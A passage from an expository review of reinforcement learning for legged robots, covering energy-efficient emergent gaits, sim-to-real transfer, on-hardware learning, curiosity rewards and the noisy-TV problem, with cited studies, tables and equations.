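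Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three speeds, using the same reward weights for all three. They compared each policy's energy use per metre with that of a conventional controller whose gait people had specified.

| Target speed | Gait that developed | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, specified gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk, moving one foot at a time | 30.7 | 87.0 |
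| 0.9 m/s | Trot, with diagonal legs moving together | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, with all feet off the ground for about half of each cycle | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The energy measurements come from simulation, but the physical robot used the same three gaits. Without the energy term, every policy made the robot tap its feet rapidly on the ground, which could burn out real motors. The slightly uneven training terrain also mattered. When Fu and colleagues repeated the training on perfectly flat ground with the energy term still in place, all ten runs produced tilted, unstable gaits. On rougher ground, the robot's steps no longer followed a fixed cycle.

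Fu and colleagues also compared the robot with animals of different sizes using the Froude number, v²/(gh), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is hip height. The robot's values of 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110 are close to those of sheep, at 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because people chose the robot's three speeds, while the sheep's values come from the speeds at which the animals change gait.

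The three gaits also depended on training each speed separately. When Fu and colleagues trained one policy for all speeds from the start, it learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speeds where trotting wasted energy. They got a single policy to use all three gaits by first training it to imitate the three separate policies. Saving energy favored a different gait at each speed, but trial and error did not reliably find all three in a single training run.

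### Removing the terms that describe a gait

Fu and colleagues left out most of the usual terms about manner of walking, but they did not test what happens when a robot trains with such terms and an energy penalty together. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, made that comparison on the Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot. Their method has no terms for how long the feet stay in the air, how many touch the ground at once or how high they lift. It has four parts:

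- a reward for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, worth at most 1.5 per time step
- a penalty of 0.008 per watt of mechanical power, introduced gradually during training
- limits on motor torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, changes in commands and the tilt of the trunk
- a map of the height of the ground around the robot

When the robot exceeds a limit, the program reduces its current and future rewards as if the attempt had some chance of ending at that moment. This chance grows with the size of the violation, up to one in four.

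Kordos and colleagues removed or added one part at a time and trained each version in simulation 12 times. They measured energy as cost of transport, which is the mechanical work of the joints divided by the robot's weight times the distance it travelled. A higher terrain level means the robot progressed to harder ground during training. The last column gives the share of time steps in which the robot exceeded the limit it broke most often.

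| Training set-up | Behaviour | Terrain level | Cost of transport | Time over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Trot | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.5% |
| No energy penalty | Bound | 3.72 | 1.18 | 0.9% |
| Full method plus rules about foot contact | Bound | 2.65 | 0.43 | 0.9% |
| No terrain map | Feels ahead with one front leg | 1.4 | – | 1.4% |
| No limits | Exploits errors in the simulator | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53.4% |

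Removing the energy penalty changed the trot into a bound, in which the front legs move together and the hind legs move together. It also more than quadrupled the cost of transport. Adding rules about air time and the number of feet on the ground produced a bound even with the energy penalty in place, and made the robot worse on rough terrain. Kordos and colleagues tried three air-time thresholds, and none restored the efficient trot.

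A conventional reward with many terms, based on the one Rudin and colleagues used, reached a terrain level of 3.0 at a cost of transport of 0.64. It differed from the full method in several ways, so the foot-contact rules can't account for the whole difference in results. The clearest evidence against those rules comes from the versions that differ only in those rules.

On rough ground in simulation, the version with no energy penalty reached a higher terrain level than the full method, but it was less reliable on the physical robot. On a course with platforms 10 and 20 centimetres high and a downward ramp, it failed all five attempts, while the full method succeeded in four of five. The bounding robot spent about a quarter of its time with no feet on the ground, which left it little room for errors in timing. When Kordos and colleagues added a 20-millisecond delay in simulation, the bounding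 robot's speed error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second, while the trotting robot's rose only from 0.19 to 0.26.

The terrain map let the robot save energy without tripping. It lifted its feet about 2.3 centimetres on flat ground and 5.7 on uneven ground. Its diagonal legs moved less in sync on uneven ground, but it still trotted.

Even this method partly guides how the robot walks. Kordos and colleagues treat the limit on trunk tilt, about 6 degrees, as a condition for safe operation, but the limit also rules out gaits that rock the body strongly. The policy's commands are offsets from a standing pose that people chose. The body also matters. McGeer's passive walker had a cost of transport of about 0.025, roughly a tenth of the Go2's in simulation, though it walked only down a smooth slope, and the Go2's figure also counts the work its motors do in braking.

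The Go2 trotted at every commanded speed, including slow speeds at which Fu and colleagues' robot walked. Kordos and colleagues suggest this may be because they penalised energy per second rather than per metre. But Fu and colleagues also penalised energy per second, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that Kordos and colleagues trained one policy for all speeds, an approach that produced too few gaits in the 2021 experiment.

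### Comparing 11 supplied gaits

If learning tends to settle on one gait, that gait may not be the best available. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (Bellegarda and Ijspeert, 2026) compared 11 gaits by supplying them to the policy, so it tests which gait works best under given conditions, not whether a gait develops unprompted.

They used a central pattern generator with one rhythm for each leg. The rhythm for leg i advances at the rate:

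θ̇ᵢ = ωᵢ + Σⱼ rⱼ wᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ − φᵢⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the leg's position in its cycle, ωᵢ is the frequency set by the policy, rⱼ is the size of another leg's rhythm, and φᵢⱼ is the gap that the gait requires between the two legs. In a trot, this gap is zero for diagonal partners and half a cycle for other pairs. The sine term slows a leg that gets too far ahead and speeds up one that falls behind. The weight wᵢⱼ was large enough to stop the policy from overriding the gait.

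The policy still controlled the size and frequency of each leg's steps, the height of the body, how high the feet lifted and how far forward they landed. It trained on all 11 gaits with the same seven-term reward, which has no term for gait. Bellegarda and Ijspeert then tested each gait on seven types of simulated terrain, at five levels of difficulty and four speeds from 0.5 to 2 metres per second. For each combination, 100 simulated robots attempted a 10-metre course.

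Every gait was best, or within 5% of the best, in at least one combination of terrain, speed and measure. The measures were cost of transport, body rotation and joint acceleration. With 140 test conditions and three measures, this standard is fairly easy to meet. The pronk, in which all four legs move together, met it only by keeping the body steady in a few of the stair tests.

The trot kept the body steadiest in more than half of the conditions but used the least energy in only about a quarter. Slower gaits such as walks usually used less energy on easy ground, while bounds and gallops used less across wide gaps. An energy penalty that leads to a trot on one course could therefore favour a different gait on another.

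Bellegarda and Ijspeert next trained a second network to choose among the 11 gaits while the first network stayed fixed. They separated the two stages because a policy that learned to choose gaits and control the legs at the same time typically settled on one gait. They trained three versions of the second network, one each to minimise power, body rotation and joint acceleration, and each version did best on the measure it was trained to minimise. On a physical robot, the network chose a walk or trot on flat ground and switched to a bound or gallop at gaps and obstacles.

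Bellegarda and Ijspeert trained another policy with the same terrain and reward but set the connections between the legs to zero, so that each leg's timing could develop independently. The policy developed a gait similar to a gallop and crossed the terrain about as reliably as the supplied gallop. It had the lowest joint acceleration in most conditions, but rarely the lowest cost of transport or the steadiest body.

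Bellegarda and Ijspeert conclude that unconstrained learning often produces an inferior gait. But their comparison favours the supplied gaits, because it sets one policy against the best of 11 gaits in each condition. Their reward also gave energy little weight. Relative to the reward for forward speed, the penalty for power was about 24 times smaller than in *LoComposition*. A stronger penalty might have produced a more efficient gait, but they did not test one.

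## Learning on physical robots and transferring from simulation

Researchers can train a walking policy in a simulator and then run it on a physical robot, an approach called simulation-to-real transfer, or they can let the robot learn from its own movements. Most choose simulation because it is faster and falls don't damage the robot. The policy then has to work despite the differences between the simulator and the real world.

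### Where simulators go wrong

Rudin and colleagues trained thousands of simulated robots together, collecting about 80 hours of experience in 20 minutes of computing. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used far more experience to train a policy for the Unitree A1. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) estimate that training that policy took about 4.5 months of experience, which a suitable simulator can produce in a day.

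Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, trace failures on real robots to errors in how simulators represent the robot's mass, its motors, its sensors and its contact with the ground. Many simulators, for example, assume that a motor delivers the commanded torque immediately. In a real motor, torque is proportional to the current i, which changes at the rate:

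di/dt = (v − R·i − k·ω) / L

Here v is the voltage, R the resistance, L the inductance, ω the motor's speed and k a constant. The current takes time to build up, and a fast-turning motor has less voltage left to produce torque. A policy trained on perfect motors may therefore command abrupt movements that real motors make late or not at all.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked on this problem with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They recorded how its motors responded to commands, trained a neural network to predict the resulting torque, and used that network in the simulator.

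### Randomised physics

Engineers can measure a robot's motors in advance, but they cannot measure every surface it will walk on. They therefore vary the friction, masses and sensor errors in simulation and push the simulated robots at random, a technique called domain randomisation. A policy that depends on one exact value for friction will fail on many of these robots, so training favours movements that work across the whole range.

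This approach has worked even on large humanoids. *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a policy trained entirely in simulation for the humanoid Digit, which is about 1.6 metres tall and weighs 45 kilograms. Using this policy, Digit walked outdoors for a week of full-day tests without falling.

Randomisation prepares a policy only for the kinds of variation included in training, and too much of it can make the policy overcautious. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) trained a policy on 4,096 simulated copies of the Unitree Go2, then tested it with shoes on the robot, which the training had not included. In simulation, the robot's speed in the commanded direction fell to 67% of its barefoot speed.

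Tsuruhara and colleagues left the original network unchanged and trained a small addition to it, with about 5,600 adjustable numbers compared with the original's 190,000. After 30,000 time steps, or 10 minutes of one robot's movement, the simulated robot recovered to 93.5%. When commanded to walk backward at 0.3 metres per second in shoes, the physical Go2 reached about 0.10 metres per second with the original policy and 0.25 with the addition.

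### A teacher with more information than the robot

The teacher-student method helps with conditions that a robot can't sense, such as a slippery floor. One policy, the *teacher*, learns in simulation with full information. A second policy, the *student*, learns to choose the same actions using just the readings a real robot would have, and only the student runs on the robot.

In *Learn to Teach*, Wu, Nal and colleagues (2025) used this method to train Digit. The teacher received the robot's exact position and speed, the physical settings of the simulation, and 187 measurements of the height of the surrounding ground. The student received noisy readings of the joints and trunk, along with the commanded speed, a clock signal and its previous action. It also had a memory of earlier readings, which can help a policy infer what it can't measure.

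The teacher learned from reward by a method similar to PPO. The student learned by reducing the average of:

|student's action − teacher's action|²

In the conventional version, researchers train the teacher first, discard the data it collected, and then train the student. This takes longer, and the finished teacher may be a poor guide. On a staircase, for example, the teacher has the exact position of each edge and can step down confidently. A student without that information may need to move more carefully, which the teacher did not need to learn.

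Wu and colleagues trained the teacher and student policies at the same time. The program recorded each moment in two forms, with full information for the teacher and noisy readings for the student, so both could learn from the same data. The student's share of the actions rose from zero to 20%, so the teacher also trained on the situations those actions led to. Training became unstable when the student's share was too large.

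In simulation, the student succeeded in 96% of tests, compared with 94% for the conventional method. The main benefit is that training needed half as many samples and about 12 fewer hours on a graphics processor. Wu and colleagues do not claim that their final policy is better.

The physical Digit walked on gravel, sand, wet grass and slopes, and climbed steps of 7 and 9 centimetres, without using cameras to measure the ground. The results on rough ground surprised Feiyang Wu, who led the project, because the simulated results had looked "not terrible, but not great", according to the team's university (Georgia Tech, 2026). Digit also crossed a whiteboard covered with poppy seeds, where the manufacturer's controller failed. The paper reports no comparison with that controller on other surfaces.

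People specified much of this gait. The reward had 21 terms, including one for putting each foot on the ground at the right time in a 0.68-second cycle. Another rewarded keeping the feet on a height path that Wu and colleagues had calculated in advance. Without this term, they could not train a policy that coped with uneven ground.

### From two hours to eight minutes

Learning on the robot itself avoids the simulator's errors, but every attempt takes real time and every fall can cause damage. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, using a version of Soft Actor-Critic. They believed this was the first time anyone had used deep reinforcement learning to teach a four-legged robot to walk without any simulation. The reward was:

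r = (x_t − x_{t−1}) − 0.05·|ä| − 0.5·|φ| − Σ max(−0.3 − q, 0)

The first term is the distance the robot moved forward since the previous time step, measured by cameras around the room. The others penalise jerky commands (ä), sideways tilt (φ) and folding either front leg under the body (q is the leg's angle in radians). Haarnoja and colleagues needed the last two penalties because the robot often failed in those ways.

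Training took about two hours and 400 attempts, though the robot was moving for only about 53 minutes. People put it back in position whenever it fell or ran out of space. It learned to walk at 0.32 metres per second. The front legs swung once per cycle while the rear legs pushed against the ground several times. The program did not require a repeating or symmetrical movement, and the gait had a wider stance and a lower body than the manufacturer's trot. Although the robot had trained only on flat ground, it managed a slope, wooden blocks and steps down in all ten repeated tests.

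Later work reduced both the training time and the need for people to reset the robot. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained Minitaur to walk forwards and backwards in about an hour and a half. *DayDreamer* (2022) describes an A1 that learned to walk in an hour. The robot's program learned to predict what would happen next and used these predictions to generate extra practice data. The robot also received rewards for rolling off its back and standing up, so it learned to recover from falls by itself.

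Smith and colleagues cut the time to 20 minutes, also on an A1, with a simpler reward:

r = r_v − 0.1·ω²

The speed reward r_v is 1 when the robot moves forward at between one and two times the target speed, and it falls steadily towards zero outside that range. The other term penalises the turning speed ω. The robot estimated its speed from its joints and motion sensor, so it could train outdoors, including on grass, mulch and a hiking trail.

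| Study | Robot | Time steps | Training time | How the robot recovered from a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues | Minitaur | 160,000 | 2 hours | People reset it |
| Ha and colleagues | Minitaur | 60,000 per direction | 1.5 hours | An engineered reset system |
| *DayDreamer* | A1 | 72,000 | 1 hour | The walking policy also learned to get up |
| Smith and colleagues | A1 | 20,000 | 20 minutes | A separate learned policy |

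Smith and colleagues used an existing learning method. They updated the critic up to 20 times for each new time step and, as in XQC, kept its internal signals at a steady scale. They also allowed each joint to move only 0.2 to 0.4 radians either side of a default pose, a limit that tests in simulation showed was crucial. After early trials on the real robot, they changed the default pose to one that led to fewer failures. The policy chose its own leg movements, but only within a range near a posture that people knew to be useful.

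In 2025, *Gait in Eight* cut training time to eight minutes on a physical four-legged robot, again with rewards for forward speed or following commands. These times reflect more than progress in learning methods, since the robots, the tasks and the amount of human help also changed.

### Why humanoids are harder

A four-legged robot can often stay upright while its policy is still poor. A humanoid has a higher centre of mass and a smaller area of support, so the same random movements soon make it fall. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Robot Trains Robot* that a fall can break the robot, and that someone has to stand it up again. They add that researchers often hang humanoids from a fixed frame for safety, but the frame drags on the robot and restricts its movements.

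Hu and colleagues replaced the frame with a robotic arm. Their humanoid, ToddlerBot, is 56 centimetres tall and weighs 3.4 kilograms. Four elastic ropes connected its shoulders to the arm, which had a force sensor and moved with the robot as it walked on a treadmill. When the robot fell, the arm lifted it back up.

ToddlerBot did not learn to walk from scratch in this set-up. It had already learned in 1,000 simulated environments with different physics. On the real robot, the program left the policy network unchanged and adjusted only a set of numbers that told the policy what kind of physics to expect. The reward was:

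r = exp(−100·(v − v*)²)

Here v is the treadmill's speed, which followed the robot's walking speed, and v* is the target. An error of 0.1 metres per second reduces the reward from 1 to 0.37. After 20 minutes of training, the robot walked about twice as fast as it had with the policy trained only in simulation.

During those 20 minutes, the arm gradually came down by 2 centimetres, so it supported less of the robot's weight. When Hu and colleagues kept the arm high throughout training, the reward rose quickly but collapsed once they lowered the arm, because the robot had come to rely on the support. After training with gradual lowering, the vertical force on the arm averaged about 1 newton, or 3% of the robot's weight, compared with 3.7 newtons, or 11%, for the same policy without the real-world adjustment.

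The task ToddlerBot did learn from scratch was swinging while hanging from the arm. It moved its legs to go higher, like a child on a playground swing. The reward measured how strongly the robot pulled back and forth on the arm. With its left and right legs restricted to matching movements, it learned a regular swing within 15 minutes. The arm's help sped up learning, but the robot never had to balance on its feet.

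Hu and colleagues cite one notable earlier case of a humanoid learning directly on hardware. Bloesch, Humplik and colleagues trained the ROBOTIS OP3, a simpler robot with 20 joints, to move forward without first training it in simulation. Bohlinger and Peters more recently developed STRIDE to make this practical for other humanoids, but they tested it only in simulation. The successful walking policies described here for larger humanoids such as Digit all came from simulation.

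### The leg "born without prior knowledge"

In 2019, the University of Southern California announced a robotic leg that seemed to learn without a simulator. Harrison and Blumenthal (2019) reported in *A Robotic Leg, Born Without Prior Knowledge, Learns to Walk* that the leg could learn a walking task after five minutes of "unstructured play" and then adapt to other tasks "without any additional programming".

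*Autonomous Functional Locomotion in a Tendon-Driven Limb via Limited Experience* (Marjaninejad, Urbina-Meléndez and colleagues, 2018) describes learning in a robotic leg with two joints, which three motors move by pulling on tendons. A carriage holds the leg above a treadmill, so it can push the belt backwards without having to balance or carry a body.

For the first five minutes, the program sent random commands to the motors and recorded how the joints moved. In 84% of the recordings, at least one joint was at or near the end of its range. This phase used no reward and no internal drive such as curiosity. The program then used the recordings to train a small neural network to estimate the motor commands that would produce a desired joint movement. At this stage the leg had learned roughly how to move its joints, but not how to walk.

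The program then used a task reward, the distance in millimetres that the leg pushed the treadmill. It described each candidate movement with ten numbers, which set the shape of a closed loop through the possible angles of the two joints. The network converted the loop into motor commands, and the leg repeated it 20 times. The program tried random loops until one moved the treadmill at least 64 millimetres, then tested small variations on the best loop so far. It retrained the network after every attempt, successful or not.

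All 15 training runs passed the 64-millimetre mark. The median best result was 188 millimetres over 20 cycles, or about 9 millimetres per cycle. The runs reached their best results after a median of 24 attempts. Different runs settled on different movements, depending on which successful loop the program found first. The runs did not tend towards movements that used less energy, which the reward did not measure.

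The press claim is fair if "programming" means writing the motor commands or choosing the leg's exact path. But people chose the reward and decided that the movement would be a repeating loop, which Marjaninejad and colleagues call "a strong assumption". The program had to find a useful shape for the loop, but it didn't have to discover that repeating a movement is a good way to travel.

*Hardware Implementation of a Zero-Prior-Knowledge Approach to Lifelong Learning in Kinematic Control* (2025) later applied the same method to a four-legged robot with tendons. The robot moves randomly for 60 seconds, then the program receives a desired movement and estimates the motor commands for it. "Zero prior knowledge" means that the program starts without knowing how the motors move the body, although it is still given the desired movement.

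## Curiosity as the only reward

The tendon-driven leg moved at random until its program received a task reward. A curiosity reward can favour some movements over others without specifying a task. The most common form is the error in the program's own predictions, so the reward is highest for movements whose results the program can't yet predict. With no other reward, a simulated humanoid learned to balance, take steps and sit down, although a rule that ended each attempt when the humanoid tilted too far also shaped what it learned.

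### How a movement becomes boring

The program trains a forward model alongside the policy. This is a network that predicts the next sensor readings from the current readings and the action. Training repeats four steps:

1. The robot acts, and the forward model predicts the result.
2. The program compares the prediction with the actual readings and calculates a reward from the error.
3. The program adjusts the policy to make actions with high rewards more likely.
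4. The program trains the forward model on the recorded movements, which reduces its future errors.

Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, used this reward:

r = tanh(10 · |ŝ − s′|²)

Here s′ is the actual next state and ŝ is the forward model's prediction, with every reading scaled between −1 and 1. The tanh function leaves small values almost unchanged and keeps large ones below 1, so a single very bad prediction can't dominate training.

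Suppose the robot swings a leg and only one reading matters, the speed of the knee. As the forward model sees more swings, the reward for the same movement shrinks:

| Stage of practice | Predicted speed | Actual speed | Error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First swings | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Some practice | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| More practice | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Familiar movement | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

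If a hop still has an error of 0.30, it now earns far more than the swing, so training shifts the policy towards hopping until hops become predictable too. With curiosity, every improvement in the forward model can change which policy is best, whereas the best policy for a fixed task reward stays the same throughout training.

Groth and colleagues therefore kept two stores of recorded movement. The forward model learned from a store that replaced old recordings at random and so held a mix of old and new experience. The policy learned from a store that discarded the oldest rewards first, because those rewards reflected errors the forward model might no longer make.

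### From early proposals to walking-like movement

Schmidhuber (2010) dates the first version of this idea to 1990. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) explained that the reward fades as predictions improve, so the controller gets "bored" and moves on. He also noted that if part of the world is random, predictions about it stay wrong, so the controller keeps earning reward there without learning anything. He proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead. In a simulated world with 100 states, some of them random, this reduced the model's errors up to ten times faster than random exploration did.

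Interest in the simpler error reward revived with Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. Their programs played video games from images, where predicting every pixel would reward irrelevant details such as leaves moving in a breeze. They trained a network to work out, from two successive images, which action the player had taken. To do this, the network had to represent the parts of the scene that the action affected. The forward model then predicted that representation, φ, and not the image itself:

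r = (η / 2) · |φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)|²

The number η scales the curiosity reward. With no reward from the game, the program got through more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and learned to kill or dodge enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest it learned this because dying limited it to a small, familiar part of the game, where it could earn little curiosity reward. Progress stopped at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. In another test, the program could not get past a point on the third level. Everything before that point was already familiar, so the reward fell almost to zero and the policy deteriorated.

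Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents with curiosity as the only reward in 54 simulated environments, most of them video games (*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, 2018). In one environment, the agent controlled the Ant, a four-legged body with eight joints. They reported "walking like" behaviour, but the evidence is a video. The environment's usual score, distance along a track, was a poor measure of the curious Ant's progress because it could move in any direction.

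### A humanoid trained on curiosity alone

Groth and colleagues described learning to walk from curiosity in more detail. They used a simulated OP3, the 20-joint humanoid that Bloesch and colleagues had taught to walk on real hardware. They trained it for 100,000 attempts of up to 10 seconds each. The policy and the forward model received 49 numbers: the joint angles, the acceleration and rotation of the body, the direction of gravity, and the smoothed motor commands.

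None of these numbers included the robot's position on the floor, so the robot earned no reward just for reaching a new place. It could earn reward by walking only because the effects on its joints and body were hard to predict.

Groth and colleagues described this sequence of behaviour:

| Attempts completed | Longest possible simulated time | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 | 5.6 hours | Stays upright, then begins to stumble forwards and backwards with small steps |
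| About 30,000 | 3.5 days | Swings its arms to take bigger steps |
| About 40,000 | 4.6 days | Balances on one foot with the other leg stretched out, then catches itself when falling backwards and learns to sit down |
| About 55,000 | 6.4 days | Returns to walking after a period of exercises on the ground, now with quick turns and backward leaps |
| After 70,000 | 8.1 days | Goes back to balancing, with added knee bends and stretches |

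This timeline shows a single training run. Groth and colleagues write that varied behaviours emerged "consistently", but they don't report how many humanoid runs learned to walk or whether the behaviours appeared in the same order. They identified most of the behaviours by watching the robot. Every 100 attempts, they also saved the policy and scored it 20 times on walking forwards and backwards, but they didn't use these scores in training. The scores changed with the robot's behaviour, but couldn't be used to identify behaviours such as sitting or balancing on one leg.

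Learning was also slower than training on a task reward. In the STRIDE experiments, simulated humanoids walked steadily after about 13 minutes of movement. The robots and learning methods differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of curiosity alone. However, rewarding unpredictable movement gives a policy no particular incentive to keep walking once it can.

### The 15-degree rule

Each attempt began with the robot standing and ended if its hips tilted more than 15 degrees from upright. Because the curiosity reward is never negative, the robot could collect more reward in a longer attempt even if its movements were no more surprising. This termination rule therefore worked much like a bonus for staying up, and Groth and colleagues attribute the robot's early ability to balance to it.

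The rule also limited which behaviours the robot could practise. Rolling over or crawling with its body horizontal would have ended the attempt, but the robot could learn to sit without breaking the rule.

Burda and colleagues had removed this kind of signal from their experiments because it can reveal the task. For example, in the video game *Breakout*, a reward of 1 for every moment the player stays alive is enough to produce a high score. They let the estimate of future reward continue beyond the end of each attempt, so dying was treated like any other event. Their programs still tended to avoid dying, because it returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict well.

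That result suggests curiosity can sometimes discourage failure without a special rule, but the same may not be true for a falling humanoid. A robot thrashing on the floor produces many collisions that are hard to predict, so curiosity might reward it for staying there. Groth and colleagues report no humanoid run without the 15-degree rule, so their experiment can't show whether curiosity alone would have taught the robot to stand.

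### Behaviours that disappear

The humanoid had one policy network, and learning a new behaviour could overwrite an old one. Whether curiosity produces walking in this experiment therefore depends partly on when someone saves the policy. If training had stopped after about 40,000 attempts, the humanoid might have balanced on one leg or sat down, whereas after 55,000 it would have walked.

Groth and colleagues proposed saving copies of the policy during training and reusing them later to help learn a specific task. They tested this on a simulated robot arm with two cubes. The arm had also trained on curiosity alone. It first pushed the cubes, then lifted them, and eventually balanced them on their edges and corners.

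A new policy was trained to lift the red cube using a task reward, while five saved curiosity policies helped it explore. Separate tests used policies saved during the first, second or third block of 10,000 attempts. Those from the second and third blocks sped up learning about as much as hand-designed extra rewards for reaching and moving the cube. The curious arm had learned sustained lifting in the third block, so some of the saved policies were already close to the new task.

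Groth and colleagues did not repeat this test with the humanoid, but the arm results make it plausible that saved walking policies would help a humanoid learn to follow commands.

### Noise that never becomes predictable

Using prediction error as a reward has a weakness called the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing random images. The agent can't learn to predict the next image, however much it practices, so the television keeps producing reward.

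Burda and colleagues put an agent in a simulated maze with a television that it could switch to a random channel. The agent received a curiosity reward and a reward for reaching a distant room. The television drastically slowed learning, but with enough training some agents still learned to reach the room reliably.

A physical robot can have the same problem without a television. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, point out that a robot rewarded for prediction error might repeatedly run into a wall. Physics determines how it bounces, but the robot can't measure its body and the wall precisely enough to predict the result. Slipping feet and hard falls could attract a walking robot in the same way. Groth and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by training only in simulation.

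One remedy is the representation that Pathak and colleagues used. When they replaced 40% of each image with white noise, their agent still learned to reach a goal every time, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse. But the agent's actions did not affect the noise in that test. The same type of representation did not prevent the slowdown in Burda and colleagues' maze, where the agent controlled the television. Many of the unpredictable events in walking, such as a slip after a bad step, also result from the robot's own actions.

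Researchers have also changed what the program predicts. In random network distillation, a network learns to reproduce the output of a second network whose random settings never change. The error shrinks as states become familiar, but the program no longer has to predict what an action will do. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) instead proposes estimating how much of each error is due to chance, so the program can discount that part.

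The remedy that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 was to reward learning progress, meaning a fall in prediction error, and not the error itself. The following example compares the two, using the error reward from Groth and colleagues:

| Experience | Earlier squared error | Current squared error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar leg swing | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0 |
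| New step that the model is learning to predict | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Random sensor reading | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0 |

An agent gets the most reward from a random sensor reading when it is rewarded for prediction error, and none when it is rewarded for progress in reducing that error. Progress is harder to measure than a single error because a program has to estimate it from noisy data. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure progress.

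More recently, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) introduced a method that rewards improvement in the forward model, and *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) proposed another improvement-based reward. *Curiosity-Critic* also compares Schmidhuber's original error and progress rewards, using a simulated agent that moves around a grid and has no legs to control. Half of the grid was predictable, and the other half showed 200 random binary values at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the average prediction error on the predictable half was 7.11 with the error reward and 2.94 with the progress reward. Even a perfect model would have an error of about 7.07 on the random half, so the model trained with the error reward predicted the predictable half about as badly as a perfect model would predict the random half.

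### Learning progress on a play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues had already used learning progress on a physical robot, a four-legged AIBO dog. They placed it on a baby's play mat with one object it could bite and another it could hit. Its sensors detected whether an object was visible, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it.

The program could not simply compare its latest errors with those from a moment earlier. If the robot switched from a hard activity to an easy one, its errors would fall even though it had learned nothing. The program therefore divided the robot's experience into regions of similar situations and actions, each with its own predictor and record of errors. Within a region, the reward was:

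progress = earlier average error − current average error

Each average covered about 25 predictions, and the program compared averages taken 15 predictions apart. It usually chose the action it expected to produce the greatest immediate progress.

In one typical run, the robot began with random actions, then mostly turned its head for a while. Next it tried biting and hitting without aiming at the right objects. Later it looked around one of the objects, bit the one it could bite, and finally hit the one it could set swinging. Nobody had programmed this order or rewarded the robot for biting or hitting.

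Each run on the physical robot took nearly a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues used recordings of several thousand actions to build a simulation and ran it 200 times. The simulated robot went through a period of frequent successful biting in every run and a period of frequent successful hitting in 78% of runs. The full sequence, from looking around to using both actions on the right objects, appeared in 34%.

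The robot did not learn to walk, and walking was not among the basic movements people had given it. Those were turning the head, biting while crouching and swinging a leg, and the program chose settings such as their direction and strength. The experiment shows that a reward for learning progress can lead a robot to practise in stages, but it does not test whether the same reward can lead a robot to coordinate its legs into a gait. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) cites later experiments in which learning progress helped robots learn several forms of locomotion.

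### Curiosity as a bonus in recent humanoids

Two recent humanoid projects used curiosity as an addition to other rewards. (In 2026, other researchers also used it as a comparison in experiments on stability.) Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Think on your feet*, trained the Noetix N1, a humanoid 95 centimetres tall, to walk, run and turn on command. Its main rewards were for matching commanded speeds and moving like recorded humans. The curiosity bonus was:

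r = 1 / √N

A program can encourage exploration by rewarding the robot for reaching states it has rarely visited. It converts each state to a short binary code, uses the codes to group similar states, and gives a reward of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the robot has been in that group. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This method doesn't need a forward model, which predicts the robot's next state.

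Huang and colleagues compared training with and without the bonus. The bonus raised the average reward and made walking backwards and turning about 2% closer to human movement on their measure. For ordinary walking and jogging, the difference was smaller than the variation between tests. The robot could follow new speed commands mainly because another part of the system estimated its speed from earlier sensor readings.

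The bonus was less successful in a harder task. Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, trained the Unitree G1 to climb onto platforms up to 0.8 metres high, more than the length of its legs. In one comparison, they combined random network distillation with a task reward that the robot received only for completing the climb, and it failed to learn the task. They concluded that curiosity encouraged varied movements but did not guide the robot towards the precise sequence of contacts that climbing requires.

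The researchers' own task reward penalised every time step in which the robot did not beat its best progress so far. With that reward, the robot completed 98.8% of simulated climbs. With the same method, the physical robot climbed onto the platform in 44 of 45 attempts.

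## Rewarding an agent for having many distinct behaviours

The curious humanoid could lose an old behaviour when it learned a new one, because its policy had no way to separate the two. Skill discovery gives the policy an extra input, the *skill vector*, and rewards it for behaving differently when that input changes, without anyone deciding in advance which behaviour goes with which vector.

### Guessing the skill from the state

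Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, described an early version of this method, usually called DIAYN after the paper's initials. Training repeats five steps:

1. At the start of an attempt, the program draws a skill vector at random. In the simplest case, the vector is just a label for one of a fixed number of skills.
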